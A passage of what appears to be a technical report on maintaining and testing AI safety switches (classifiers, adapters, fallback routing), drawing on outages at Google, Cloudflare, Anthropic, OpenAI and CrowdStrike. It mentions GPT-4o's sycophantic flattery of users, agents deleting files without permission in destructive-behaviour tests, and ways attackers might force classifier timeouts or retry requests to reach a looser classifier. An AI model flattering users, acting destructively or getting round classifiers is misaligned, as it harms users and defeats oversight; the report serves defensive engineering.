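Measuring a small effect takes many tests. Suppose an adapter used to cut the share of attacks that succeed from 2 percent to 1 percent. To check whether it still does, the provider would need about 2,300 attack prompts with the adapter on and another 2,300 with it off, which by the usual statistical standards gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that size. By contrast, an ordinary software test can often show in seconds whether a function still works.

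Age and inactivity are also poor signs that a safety switch has lost its purpose. DoorDash classifies a flag as stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has archived or retired it, and it isn't on a list of exceptions. A good trigger for dangerous biology requests might need no changes for a year, and it might rarely fire because such requests are rare. Under DoorDash's rule, it would count as stale unless someone had put it on the exceptions list.

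A release flag can be deleted when it reaches its expiry date, but a safety switch should stay on until someone has reviewed it. The review can also separate the permanent part of a safeguard from the temporary part. Fable 5 may need some biology safeguard for as long as the model exists, but the near-total block at launch was a stopgap that warranted an expiry date.

### Owners, expiry dates and removal tests

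A flag's owner must decide whether it stays. At DoorDash, a daily program finds stale flags, opens a ticket for each and assigns it to the flag's creator. The company still had 1,659 stale flags in May 2026, so assigning an owner is not enough. The backlog might have been larger without the tickets, but Chandratre and Datar give no figures from before DoorDash began using them.

Kubernetes goes further and writes removal deadlines into its flag definitions. For example, one flag has a note that its feature became stable in version 1.33 and that developers should remove the flag in 1.36. But the countdown starts only when the feature becomes stable. HPAScaleToZero has been in the earliest test stage since 2019, so its countdown has apparently never begun. A provider that plans to remove a restriction "when the classifier improves" could have the same problem. A calendar date would force a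 decision even if the classifier never improved.

Each new checkpoint is another natural time for a review, because the provider must retest its adapters and steering strengths anyway. GitLab and Kubernetes both seem to do much of their clean-up around releases.

Some practitioners recommend a "one-in-one-out" rule, which requires a team to remove an old flag before adding a new one. In the example with 192 configurations, replacing an adapter instead of adding one would keep the total the same. Tërnava suggests the rule for projects that gain five or more flags a month, but that threshold comes from only two projects, and the study didn't test whether the rule works.

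The evidence is better for tools that make flags easier to remove. Uber built Piranha to delete the code behind obsolete flags. A flag becomes obsolete when all users have the feature or when an experiment has failed (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, *Introducing Piranha*, 2020). According to SiliconANGLE (2020), the tool looks for flags that nobody has modified for a set period, such as eight weeks, and checks whether they are in active use. Piranha generated changes to remove 1,381 stale flags at Uber. Gitar, a company that sells similar tools and employs some of Piranha's developers, puts the later total at thousands of flags and more than half a million lines of code.

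Piranha didn't suit DoorDash's codebase, where the name of a flag, the code that reads it and the code that depends on it are in different files. DoorDash used AI agents instead. One agent looks up the flag's current value in the live system and proposes which behaviour to keep. After an engineer confirms the choice, another agent removes the flag, runs the tests and submits the change for review.

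Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 without changes and 14 after small revisions. In the other five, the agent left some of the old code behind and an engineer had to finish the job. Removal averaged $4.79 and 13.8 minutes per flag. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of the 50 changes, but with a sample this small, the true bug rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

Looking up the live value matters most for safety switches. The value written in the code can differ from the one in use. Suppose the code sets an adapter's strength to α = 0 by default, but the live configuration sets it to 1. A tool that deletes the setting and keeps the default would turn the adapter off for everyone, and every test might still pass.

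To test whether a variant can be removed, the provider therefore has to compare how the current model behaves with and without the old adapter, vector or prompt text, both on attacks and on ordinary work such as coding. If the two versions perform about equally well, the provider can delete the old part. If attacks succeed more often without it, the part still has a purpose and needs an owner and a new review date.

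Deletion should also cover every server, and a retired name should never be reused with a new meaning. If something requests a retired variant, the system should refuse and alert a person on duty. Knight's system sent 97 messages about a retired function to people who had no reason to read them.

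## Wrong settings in live systems: misconfiguration outages

A setting can also be wrong from the moment someone makes it. In 2025, blank fields in one policy disrupted Google Cloud worldwide, and an oversized data file stopped much of Cloudflare's network. Each time, the faulty code was already running, and new data triggered the failure. AI services have had similar failures, but often the only symptom was worse answers, and companies took weeks to find the cause.

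### Why code review misses wrong settings

An engineer reviewing a code change before it goes live can confirm that flagged requests will go to whichever model is named in the settings, but can't check the name an operator will enter later.

Settings also tend to change faster and spread more widely than code. Cloudflare rebuilt the file that caused its outage every five minutes, because bots change their tactics quickly. Google released new code one region at a time but copied new policies to every region within seconds. When a new jailbreak circulates, an AI provider will likewise want a stricter classifier threshold everywhere that day.

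Companies also often test settings less than code. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), which describes the repairs after the company's outages, teams could already release settings gradually but did so inconsistently because it took so much effort.

### What the studies found

Yin, Ma and colleagues examined 546 real misconfigurations in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (2011). Of these, 309 came from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source systems, including the database MySQL. Wrong parameter values caused 70 to 85.5 percent of the cases, depending on the system. Between 38.1 and 53.7 percent of the wrong values broke a clear rule, such as a required format, so an automatic checker could have caught them. The rest were valid but wrong for the situation. Such a checker would accept a threshold of 0.9, for example,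 even if the provider meant 0.6.

Some wrong settings do no harm until the system needs them. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examines these latent errors. It looks at settings that control reliability and failure handling, which a program may not use until something else breaks. Depending on the system, 14.0 to 93.2 percent of these settings had no special code checking them at startup. The paper also presents PCheck, a tool that imitates at startup how the program would later use a setting. It caught more than 75 percent of the real latent errors tested.

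A fallback model is a setting of this kind, because nothing uses it until a classifier fires. According to Anthropic, its API immediately rejects a request if a named fallback model isn't permitted or doesn't support a feature the request uses, even if no classifier would have fired. But the API doesn't check in advance whether the fallback model has enough capacity, so a rate limit that is too low goes unnoticed until many requests fall back at once.

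For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) collected news stories and public reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. Configuration accounted for roughly a tenth of the outages with a known cause, fewer than upgrades, network failures or software bugs did. These categories overlap, though, because an outage can have more than one cause. The Google outage below needed both a bug and a bad policy, so a researcher could count it under either bugs or configuration.

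Later work has concentrated on such combinations. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (2020), Sun, Cheng and colleagues ran the existing software tests of five cloud systems with the configuration values intended for the live service. This can expose a dormant bug that a check of the value alone would miss. The method needs tests with clear right answers, which are harder to write for a model's behaviour than for ordinary code.

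### Google Cloud, June 2025

A program called Service Control checks each request to Google Cloud's programming interfaces and enforces policies and quotas (limits on use). Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. The new code would crash the program when it read a blank field. Google released the code region by region, but this failed to reveal the fault because no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty lines didn't run.

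At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. Within seconds it had spread to every region, and Service Control began to crash and restart repeatedly worldwide.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Google had built an off switch for the new check, and engineers finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they relied on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's public status system, so customers got the first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

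The off switch worked, but someone had to use it, and the code had no safe default, such as ignoring a policy it couldn't read. Google also concluded that a feature flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, the test environment it uses before a release. The flag would have helped there only if staging also contained a policy that triggered the faulty code.

A blank field could do less noticeable damage in a safety adapter's settings. Suppose a provider stores the adapter's strength α for each account, and an update leaves the field empty. If the software treats an empty field as 0, the adapter is off and everything else works normally. In Apple's design, where λ = 0 gives the adapter full control, the same mistake would make the model overcautious. The software should reject an empty field in either case, because 0 is a meaningful value.

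### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses.

On November 18, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to improve security (Cloudflare, 2025). The change worked as planned, but the query that built the feature file was written to read only one set of tables. With the new permissions, it also read a second set and listed many features twice.

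The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the code had no way to continue without a valid file, so it crashed. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but going from 60 features to over 200 takes more than a tripling, so one of these figures is probably loose.)

The first customers saw errors at 11:28 UTC, 23 minutes after the permissions change. At first the network kept recovering and failing again because Cloudflare was updating the database in stages. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one otherwise. The pattern looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too. Engineers stopped the distribution of new files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing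 by 14:30.

Cloudflare's older proxy software, which customers were gradually moving off, kept running with the same bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked likely bots also blocked many real visitors.

An AI safety switch that fails quietly is more worrying than one that fails visibly. Suppose a risk classifier breaks and the service records a score of zero for every request. If zero means "harmless", dangerous requests reach the strongest model and ordinary users notice nothing. If the broken classifier instead marks every request as risky, users will probably complain within minutes.

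### Anthropic's misrouted requests, August 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's system began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ (2025) also reported.

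These requests went to an unintended variant by accident, not because a classifier had flagged them. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message.

Sticky routing concentrated the bad answers among fewer users. If each request had independently had a 0.8 percent chance of going wrong, a user who sent 500 requests would have had a 98 percent chance of at least one bad answer, but only about four bad answers on average. With sticky routing, some users get bad answers repeatedly, and their reports can sound exaggerated to everyone else.

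Misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's, so a customer on Google's platform could truthfully report that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic acknowledged that its benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the decline, both because they weren't sensitive enough and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Simple arithmetic supports the first reason. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model normally answers 80 percent correctly. At the initial rate, the system would misroute four questions. Even if the model got all four wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.8 points, while chance alone moves such a score by about 1.8 points. In the worst hour, the system would misroute 80 questions. If accuracy on those fell from 80 to 70 percent, the total score would drop by 1.6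 points, which is still less than the variation expected from chance.

This assumes that the test goes through the same router as customers' requests. A test run on a separate copy of the model would not detect misrouting, however frequent it was. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Two other faults made the search harder. A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Teams that remove old switches face the same risk, since a switch that looks obsolete may be hiding an unknown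 fault.

Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status entry for the incident, dates the misrouting from August 5 to September 4. Its first post is from September 9, five weeks after the problem began.

### Claude Code, spring 2026

A similar episode occurred seven months later, despite better evaluations. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that the model had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, which did not affect the API.

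The first was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Users could raise it again, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

The second was an ordinary code bug. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked the reasons for its earlier decisions, much like a model that takes over after a fallback. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle.

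The third was a line of text Anthropic added on April 16, instructing the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. In a broader set of evaluations run later, scores on one fell by 3 percent, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Each of these changes altered a setting or instruction that a safety switch might also use, though none was itself a safety switch. Adding a cautionary paragraph to the prompt for flagged users could lower the quality of the code the model writes for them in the same way. The provider would have fewer complaints to learn from, because fewer people would get the paragraph.

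### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI had two routing problems within an hour of each other, only one of which produced errors.

The less visible change was the switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which a customer's log in *Ask HN* recorded at 20:41 UTC. The customer had turned on detailed logging because Codex had become slower and felt different.

The other problem was an outage. OpenAI (2026) reported that a configuration resource needed to route requests was deleted by mistake during a routine deployment. Successful ChatGPT conversation requests fell by about 35 percent at the worst point, and some Codex cloud operations also failed. Service recovered within 20 minutes as new servers started with the right configuration.

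The outage began at 21:20 UTC, 39 minutes after the log entry, and the affected servers rejected requests instead of passing them to an older model. The deleted configuration therefore can't explain the switch to GPT-5.2.

A more likely cause is a bug in OpenAI's cyber checks that mistakenly flagged some customers. The router, working normally, would then have sent them to the weaker model. OpenAI apparently fixed the bug without any action from customers. But the same customer later reported another switch, so either the fix was incomplete or the ordinary monitor had flagged the account again.

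One customer's log isn't enough to determine how many people the bug affected or how long it lasted, and OpenAI's outage report covers only the deleted configuration. There is better evidence about whether users were told of rerouting. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes what appears to be a statement from OpenAI that it planned to add rerouting notices to all versions of Codex. So in mid-February a customer could be switched from the model they had selected and learn of it only from a log, but by the end of April Vaughan described a notice in the product.

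Customers can't easily tell a bug from an overcautious threshold, because both produce the same weaker answers. Vaughan describes a user who was flagged in April, after the February bug, during routine work on a program's interface. OpenAI's staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier.

The company can see much more in its totals. Suppose Codex handles 100,000 requests an hour and normally reroutes 1 percent of them. If flags are independent, the hourly count of rerouted requests should usually stay within about 60 of 1,000. A bug that raised the count to 1,200 would stand out within an hour, although each affected customer would see only a few odd answers. Real flags come in clusters, so an alarm would need a wider margin, but a large jump should still be obvious.

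### Errors last minutes, worse answers last weeks

Anthropic has also had obvious failures. Its *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that a network misconfiguration dropped requests to several Claude models for 78 minutes on December 14, 2025. The table compares this outage with the other incidents of known length.

| Incident | What was wrong | Main symptom | Time until the main fix |
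|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Deleted routing configuration | Errors | 20 minutes |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Network routing | Errors | 78 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank policy fields | Errors | 40 minutes; up to 2 h 40 min in one region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized feature file | Errors | About 3 hours |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Length limits in the prompt | Weaker coding | 4 days |
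| Claude Code, March 2026 | Reasoning cleared every turn | Forgetfulness | 15 days |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Requests sent to wrong servers | Worse answers | 30 days |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Lower default effort | Less capable answers | 34 days |

The sample is small, and companies may never notice or report short declines in quality. But the shortest quality problem lasted about 30 times as long as the longest outage took to reach its main fix, and Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it found that problem.

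A misconfigured safety switch would usually belong in the lower half of the table. Fallback is designed to return a fluent answer, so ordinary error monitoring would record a success whether the switch fired correctly, fired by mistake or failed to fire.

### When the trigger or the fallback model is unavailable

The switch can also break if its classifier stops responding or its fallback model runs out of capacity. The provider has to decide beforehand whether the system should then serve the unrestricted variant, serve the restricted one, or stop. Engineers say a system fails open if it carries on without a check and fails closed if it refuses requests.

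After their outages, the companies mostly chose to keep serving traffic when something fails. Google planned to make Service Control fail open. OpenAI began work to let conversation requests succeed even when some components fail. Cloudflare now keeps the last working configuration if a new one is unreadable. If no earlier one is available, it decides case by case whether to fail open or closed, and Bot Management fails open.

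These are sensible choices for quotas and bot scores. If a quota check is off for an hour, some customers use more than they should. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a safety classifier, and a provider that applies a general "fail open" rule to every component could disable its safeguards without anyone deciding to.

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier normally catches nine of those ten. If the classifier is down for an hour and the system fails open, nine additional dangerous requests reach the strong model. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they ask for, since nine requests for simple malware might do little harm, while one for help with a biological weapon could do a great deal. An attacker who learned how to make the classifier time out, perhaps with very long inputs, could also cause the failure on purpose.

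Serving the restricted variant to everyone avoids that risk but needs a lot of spare capacity. If 5 percent of a million hourly requests normally fall back, the restricted variant handles 50,000 an hour, but it would have to handle the full million if the classifier failed. A system with two stages of checks needs less spare capacity if only the second-stage classifier fails, because the provider could treat everything the first stage escalates as flagged. More harmless requests would fall back, but most traffic would be unaffected.

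When an update is bad, the old configuration is often the best substitute, but it lacks whatever the update was meant to add. If Anthropic had gone back to its June cyber classifier after a faulty July update, Fable 5 would have kept working but would again have been vulnerable to the technique in the Amazon report.

Adapters and steering vectors fail open by default, because a model without its adapter runs as the original model. So the serving software has to confirm that a required adapter has loaded, and refuse the request if it hasn't.

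If Fable 5 declines a request and the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, Anthropic's API returns Fable 5's refusal, sometimes with the name of another model to try directly. This keeps dangerous requests blocked, but also harmless ones that the classifier flagged by mistake. A person in a chat may have to try again later, but an unattended agent may stop halfway through a task.

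The two failures can also make each other worse. Suppose a service that gets 10,000 requests a minute reserves capacity for 500 fallbacks a minute, and a faulty classifier update raises the share of flagged requests from 5 to 20 percent. The fallback model can answer only a quarter of the 2,000 flagged requests, and the other 1,500 get refusals. With sticky routing, later turns from the same conversations would also go to the overloaded model, even after the provider corrected the classifier.

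## Gradual release and testing of variants

Engineers could have stopped the blank policy fields that disrupted Google Cloud if the fields had gone to one small region first. A canary release, which applies a change to a small share of traffic first, is good at catching crashes and sudden jumps in false alarms. It is much worse at detecting slightly weaker answers after a switch that rarely happens, so providers need other tests for those.

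### A canary release, step by step

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on reliability, describes the method in detail. Suppose an AI provider handles a million requests an hour and wants to release a stricter cyber classifier:

1. **Choose the share.** The provider applies the new classifier to 1 percent of accounts, which send about 10,000 requests an hour. The smaller the share, the smaller the damage. In Google's example, a bad release fails 20 percent of the requests it gets, but with 5 percent of traffic it raises the overall error rate by only 1 point.
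2. **Hold a control group.** Other accounts keep the old classifier over the same hours. Comparing the canary with the previous week would be riskier, because people use a service differently at weekends and many other things change with time.
3. **Pick the measures.** Google advises using a few measures that reflect problems users would notice, perhaps a dozen at most. Here they might include errors, delays and the share of coding requests that fall back. The provider also has to decide what counts as acceptable.
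4. **Wait.** The canary must run long enough to see a representative mix of requests, including those at busy times.
5. **Widen or roll back.** If the canary does much worse than the control group, the provider restores the old classifier. Otherwise it moves to a larger share, where it can also check subtler measures.

A provider can detect a rise in false alarms quickly. If 1 percent of requests normally fall back, detecting a rise to 1.2 percent takes about 43,000 requests in each group, which this canary collects in a little over four hours. Flags cluster on particular users, so a careful provider would wait longer, probably days rather than months.

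Google also warns that the two groups can affect each other. If the canary answers a user's first request and the control answers the second, the canary's answer may change what the user asks the control. In an agent session, nearly every call depends on earlier ones, so the provider should assign each account to a single group. A canary should also last at least as long as one unit of work, which for an agent may be several hours.

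Security is another reason to assign variants by account rather than by request. Suppose the provider tests a looser classifier on a random 1 percent of requests. An attacker who sends the same request 200 times has an 87 percent chance of reaching the looser classifier at least once.

### Facebook and Microsoft

Facebook automated most of these steps because it changed its configuration thousands of times a day. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes four safeguards. A program checked each new setting against fixed rules, and engineers reviewed the change as carefully as they reviewed code. If the change affected the products people used, automatic tests ran it in a sandbox. A canary tool then applied the change in stages, for example to 20 servers and then to a full cluster of thousands. Each stage had its own criteria for passing, such as a limit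 on how far the click-through rate could fall below the rate on servers with the old setting.

The canary took about 10 minutes, after which the change reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds. Facebook introduced new features more slowly. A typical feature went first to 1, 10 and then 100 percent of employees, then to 5 percent of users in one region, and finally to 1, 10 and then 100 percent of users worldwide.

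Ten minutes is long enough to see a server crash, but not to learn whether a model's answers on an uncommon subject have worsened. A new steering strength probably needs both a quick schedule to catch crashes and a slow one to catch changes in behaviour.

The two schedules may also need different groups. Facebook's engineers point out in ACM Queue that testing a setting on 1 percent of users doesn't protect the rest if the setting crashes servers they share. An adapter that uses too much memory could likewise disrupt customers who never use it.

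Microsoft's Azure cloud service had more than 300 rollouts a day, often several on the same group of machines. When something failed, engineers had to work out which rollout, if any, was responsible. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this automatically and stops the rollout it identifies as the cause.

Over eight months of updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early. When it identified a rollout as the cause of a failure, it was right 92.4 percent of the time, and it stopped 99.2 percent of suspicious rollouts before they reached full production. The paper reports no misses, counting only bad rollouts that caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults could have got through.

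Gandalf makes a quick decision in about 5 minutes and a more thorough one in about 3 hours, then continues monitoring for 30 days because some faults appear late. Engineers found one fault more than 32 hours after the update that caused it. Another faulty update deleted a folder, but nothing failed until a later, harmless update needed it, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. An AI provider could also blame the wrong update if it changed a classifier on Monday and the fallback model on Wednesday, since a fault in Monday's change might not appear until Thursday, when a long conversation switched to the fallback model.

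People can also overrule a canary's correct warning. At Azure, one team insisted that the failures Gandalf had found were unrelated to its update, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and the team then found the fault in its code. BestHub's summary of Facebook's paper mentions an engineer who ignored a canary's rejection and caused crashes.

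There is less evidence on how many failures canaries prevent overall. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Chamley, of Google Cloud. The figure is self-reported but seems plausible, and it implies that most incidents need some other safeguard.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. In 2024 it sent customers two kinds of update. New versions of the program itself, called the sensor, went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new attack patterns skipped these stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classifies these files as configuration data, not code.

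CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one such file crashed Windows:

1. In February, a new sensor version introduced a type of detection rule with 21 input fields. The code that ran the rules supplied only 20 values.
2. CrowdStrike's tests, and the first rules it released, accepted anything in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never tried to read the missing value.
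3. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checked new rules approved it because it also expected 21 values.
4. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it had by then affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet received it. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the others by hand, and ten days later about 99 percent of the sensors were online.

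The staged release of the sensor in February couldn't have exposed the fault, because no rule used the 21st field yet. Google's new quota check went unnoticed for the same reason. A staged release of the July file probably would have exposed the sensor fault, since an affected machine crashed the next time Windows reported a common kind of activity. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

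A new model gets months of testing. An AI provider may be tempted to test a new classifier less, because it may have to stop a jailbreak that is already spreading. A canary release also leaves the control group vulnerable for as long as the comparison lasts.

For an urgent restriction, the provider could reasonably run a canary for about an hour, long enough to catch crashes and a large jump in false alarms, and then apply the restriction to everyone. Loosening a classifier is rarely as urgent, and attackers keep any information they get through a mistake even after the provider fixes it, so a slower release makes sense.

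### The arithmetic of rare switches

Suppose the provider now wants to replace the model that answers flagged requests. It is worried about a specific kind of bad answer, such as an agent deleting files without permission, and wants to know if the rate has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The number of flagged requests needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

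Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500.

Only flagged requests go to the fallback model, and a narrow safeguard might flag just 0.03 percent of traffic. To collect 23,500 flagged requests, each group needs 23,500 ÷ 0.0003, or about 78 million requests, so two equal groups need 157 million. If the canary gets 1 percent of traffic, the whole service has to handle 7.8 billion requests before the canary group is large enough. At a million requests an hour, this takes almost 11 months.

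If the provider uses the other 99 percent of traffic as the control group, it knows the old rate almost exactly. This roughly halves the total, to about 4 billion requests or five and a half months. That is still too slow to be useful, because Fable 5's safeguards changed at least three times in its first summer.

Larger faults are much easier to find. If the new model's success rate on flagged tasks fell from 80 to 70 percent, about 290 flagged requests per group would be enough to detect the drop, and the 1 percent canary would collect them in about four days. The provider would have to compare only the flagged requests, though, because an average over all traffic would hardly change. Anthropic's evaluations missed its 2025 misrouting partly because unaffected requests diluted the average in this way, even though that fault affected far more than 0.03 percent of requests.

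These figures also hold only if someone can recognise every bad answer. With tens of thousands of answers to read, the provider would probably use another model as a grader. If the grader marks 1 percent of good answers as bad, the apparent rates become about 1.1 and 1.2 percent, and the number of answers needed per group rises from 23,500 to about 180,000, almost eight times as many.

A canary is even less informative about dangerous requests that the classifier misses. If ten requests in a million are dangerous, a 1 percent canary gets about one of them every ten hours. A classifier that misses more dangerous requests also tends to raise fewer false alarms, so it may look better on every other measure. Only a prepared set of attacks can reveal the misses in a reasonable time.

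### Replays, forced switches and shadow runs

A provider can collect flagged requests faster by reusing requests it already has. OpenAI has developed a method for replaying old conversations, called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how the researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just before an answer. The new model writes that answer, and an automated system checks it for misbehaviour. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers repeat the measurement on real traffic to see how accurate the simulation's forecast was.

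The researchers tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in GPT-5-series models, such as lying about tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the replays correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92 percent of the time. The models also showed about as much awareness of being tested in the replays as in real use, which was not the case in traditional evaluations.

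But a random sample would contain few flagged requests. gmagazine reports that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In the example above, the bad answer occurs in 0.1 percent of the 0.03 percent of requests that fall back, or about one in 3.3 million requests. The provider should therefore replay only the flagged requests from its logs. Both fallback models can answer the same requests, so a log of 78 million requests is enough for the comparison.

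Privacy rules limit what a provider can replay. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used. A security firm that opts out would be missing from such a sample, although its work might often set off the cyber classifier. Outside evaluators usually have no access to these logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute.

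Replaying only one answer is also a poor test of an agent, whose mistakes may come several steps after a handoff. Anthropic's tests of destructive behaviour allowed up to eight actions per run. When a model asked to read a file, the test returned the real one if the original session had used it. For other actions, Claude Opus 4.7 made up a plausible result, guided by a long description of the original system. Anthropic chose eight actions because fewer than 2 percent of runs in early experiments turned destructive after that point. A provider could test handoffs the same way, but the results would depend on how realistic the invented responses were.

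The provider can also force the switch in tests. It moves a random half of ordinary coding tasks to the fallback model partway through, whether or not a classifier has fired. The comparison then needs 47,000 test runs instead of millions of live requests.

Random selection would also fix the Terminal-Bench comparison, where the classifier may have picked harder tasks. But ordinary tasks differ from flagged ones, and a fallback model might repair a website well but struggle with a security audit. It would be best to force the switch on both kinds of task and report the results separately. A provider should also use these tests to check, before live use, what happens if the classifier times out or an adapter's strength is left blank.

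The third option is a shadow run, which Google calls traffic teeing. The system sends a copy of each flagged request to the new fallback model while the current one answers the user. The provider compares the two answers and discards the new model's answer. Because no user depends on the new model, the provider can copy all flagged requests instead of 1 percent of them. At a million requests an hour, it collects 23,500 flagged requests in a little over three days.

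| Test | What it takes | Time at a million requests an hour | Who gets the untested model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% canary, equal control group | 7.8 billion live requests | 11 months | 1% of accounts, when flagged |
| 1% canary, all other traffic as control | About 4 billion live requests | 5.5 months | 1% of accounts, when flagged |
| Even split | 157 million live requests | 6.5 days | Half of accounts, when flagged |
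| Shadow run | 78 million live requests | 3.3 days | Nobody |
| Forced switch | 47,000 test runs | Depends on computing power | Nobody |

Shadow runs take little extra compute for a switch this rare, since the system generates a second answer to only 0.03 percent of requests. They work less well for agents, because running the shadow model's commands could delete real files or send real e-mails. The provider can therefore compare only the next step each model proposes. Google also warns that copies can interfere with the live service through anything the two share, such as a cache.

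If the shadow model is a stronger one without safeguards, its answers to flagged requests may include working attack code, so the provider needs to protect those answers.

A sensible order for testing a new fallback model would be forced switches, then a shadow run, then a short canary. The canary would still be needed because only live use shows how people respond to the new answers and whether the model has enough capacity.

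### GPT-4o, April 2025

More traffic doesn't help if the provider measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

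OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests it ran before releasing the update. The update did well in offline evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions.

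The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt also switched variants at runtime, and OpenAI could do it sooner than it could replace the model.

A longer canary with the same measures would probably not have prevented the release. People often enjoy flattery, so a larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. OpenAI had also added a reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

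Satisfaction scores are similarly misleading for safety switches. Users who get a refusal or a weaker answer are likely to rate it lower even when the switch was right. A provider that tuned its classifier to raise these scores would gradually make it more permissive. The provider could avoid this by having experts judge a sample of flagged requests without knowing which classifier handled them.

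OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to expert testers even when the metrics are good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. Expert judgement is hard to score against a fixed threshold, but in this case only the expert testers noticed the fault.

### Auditing Fable 5 with its safeguards on

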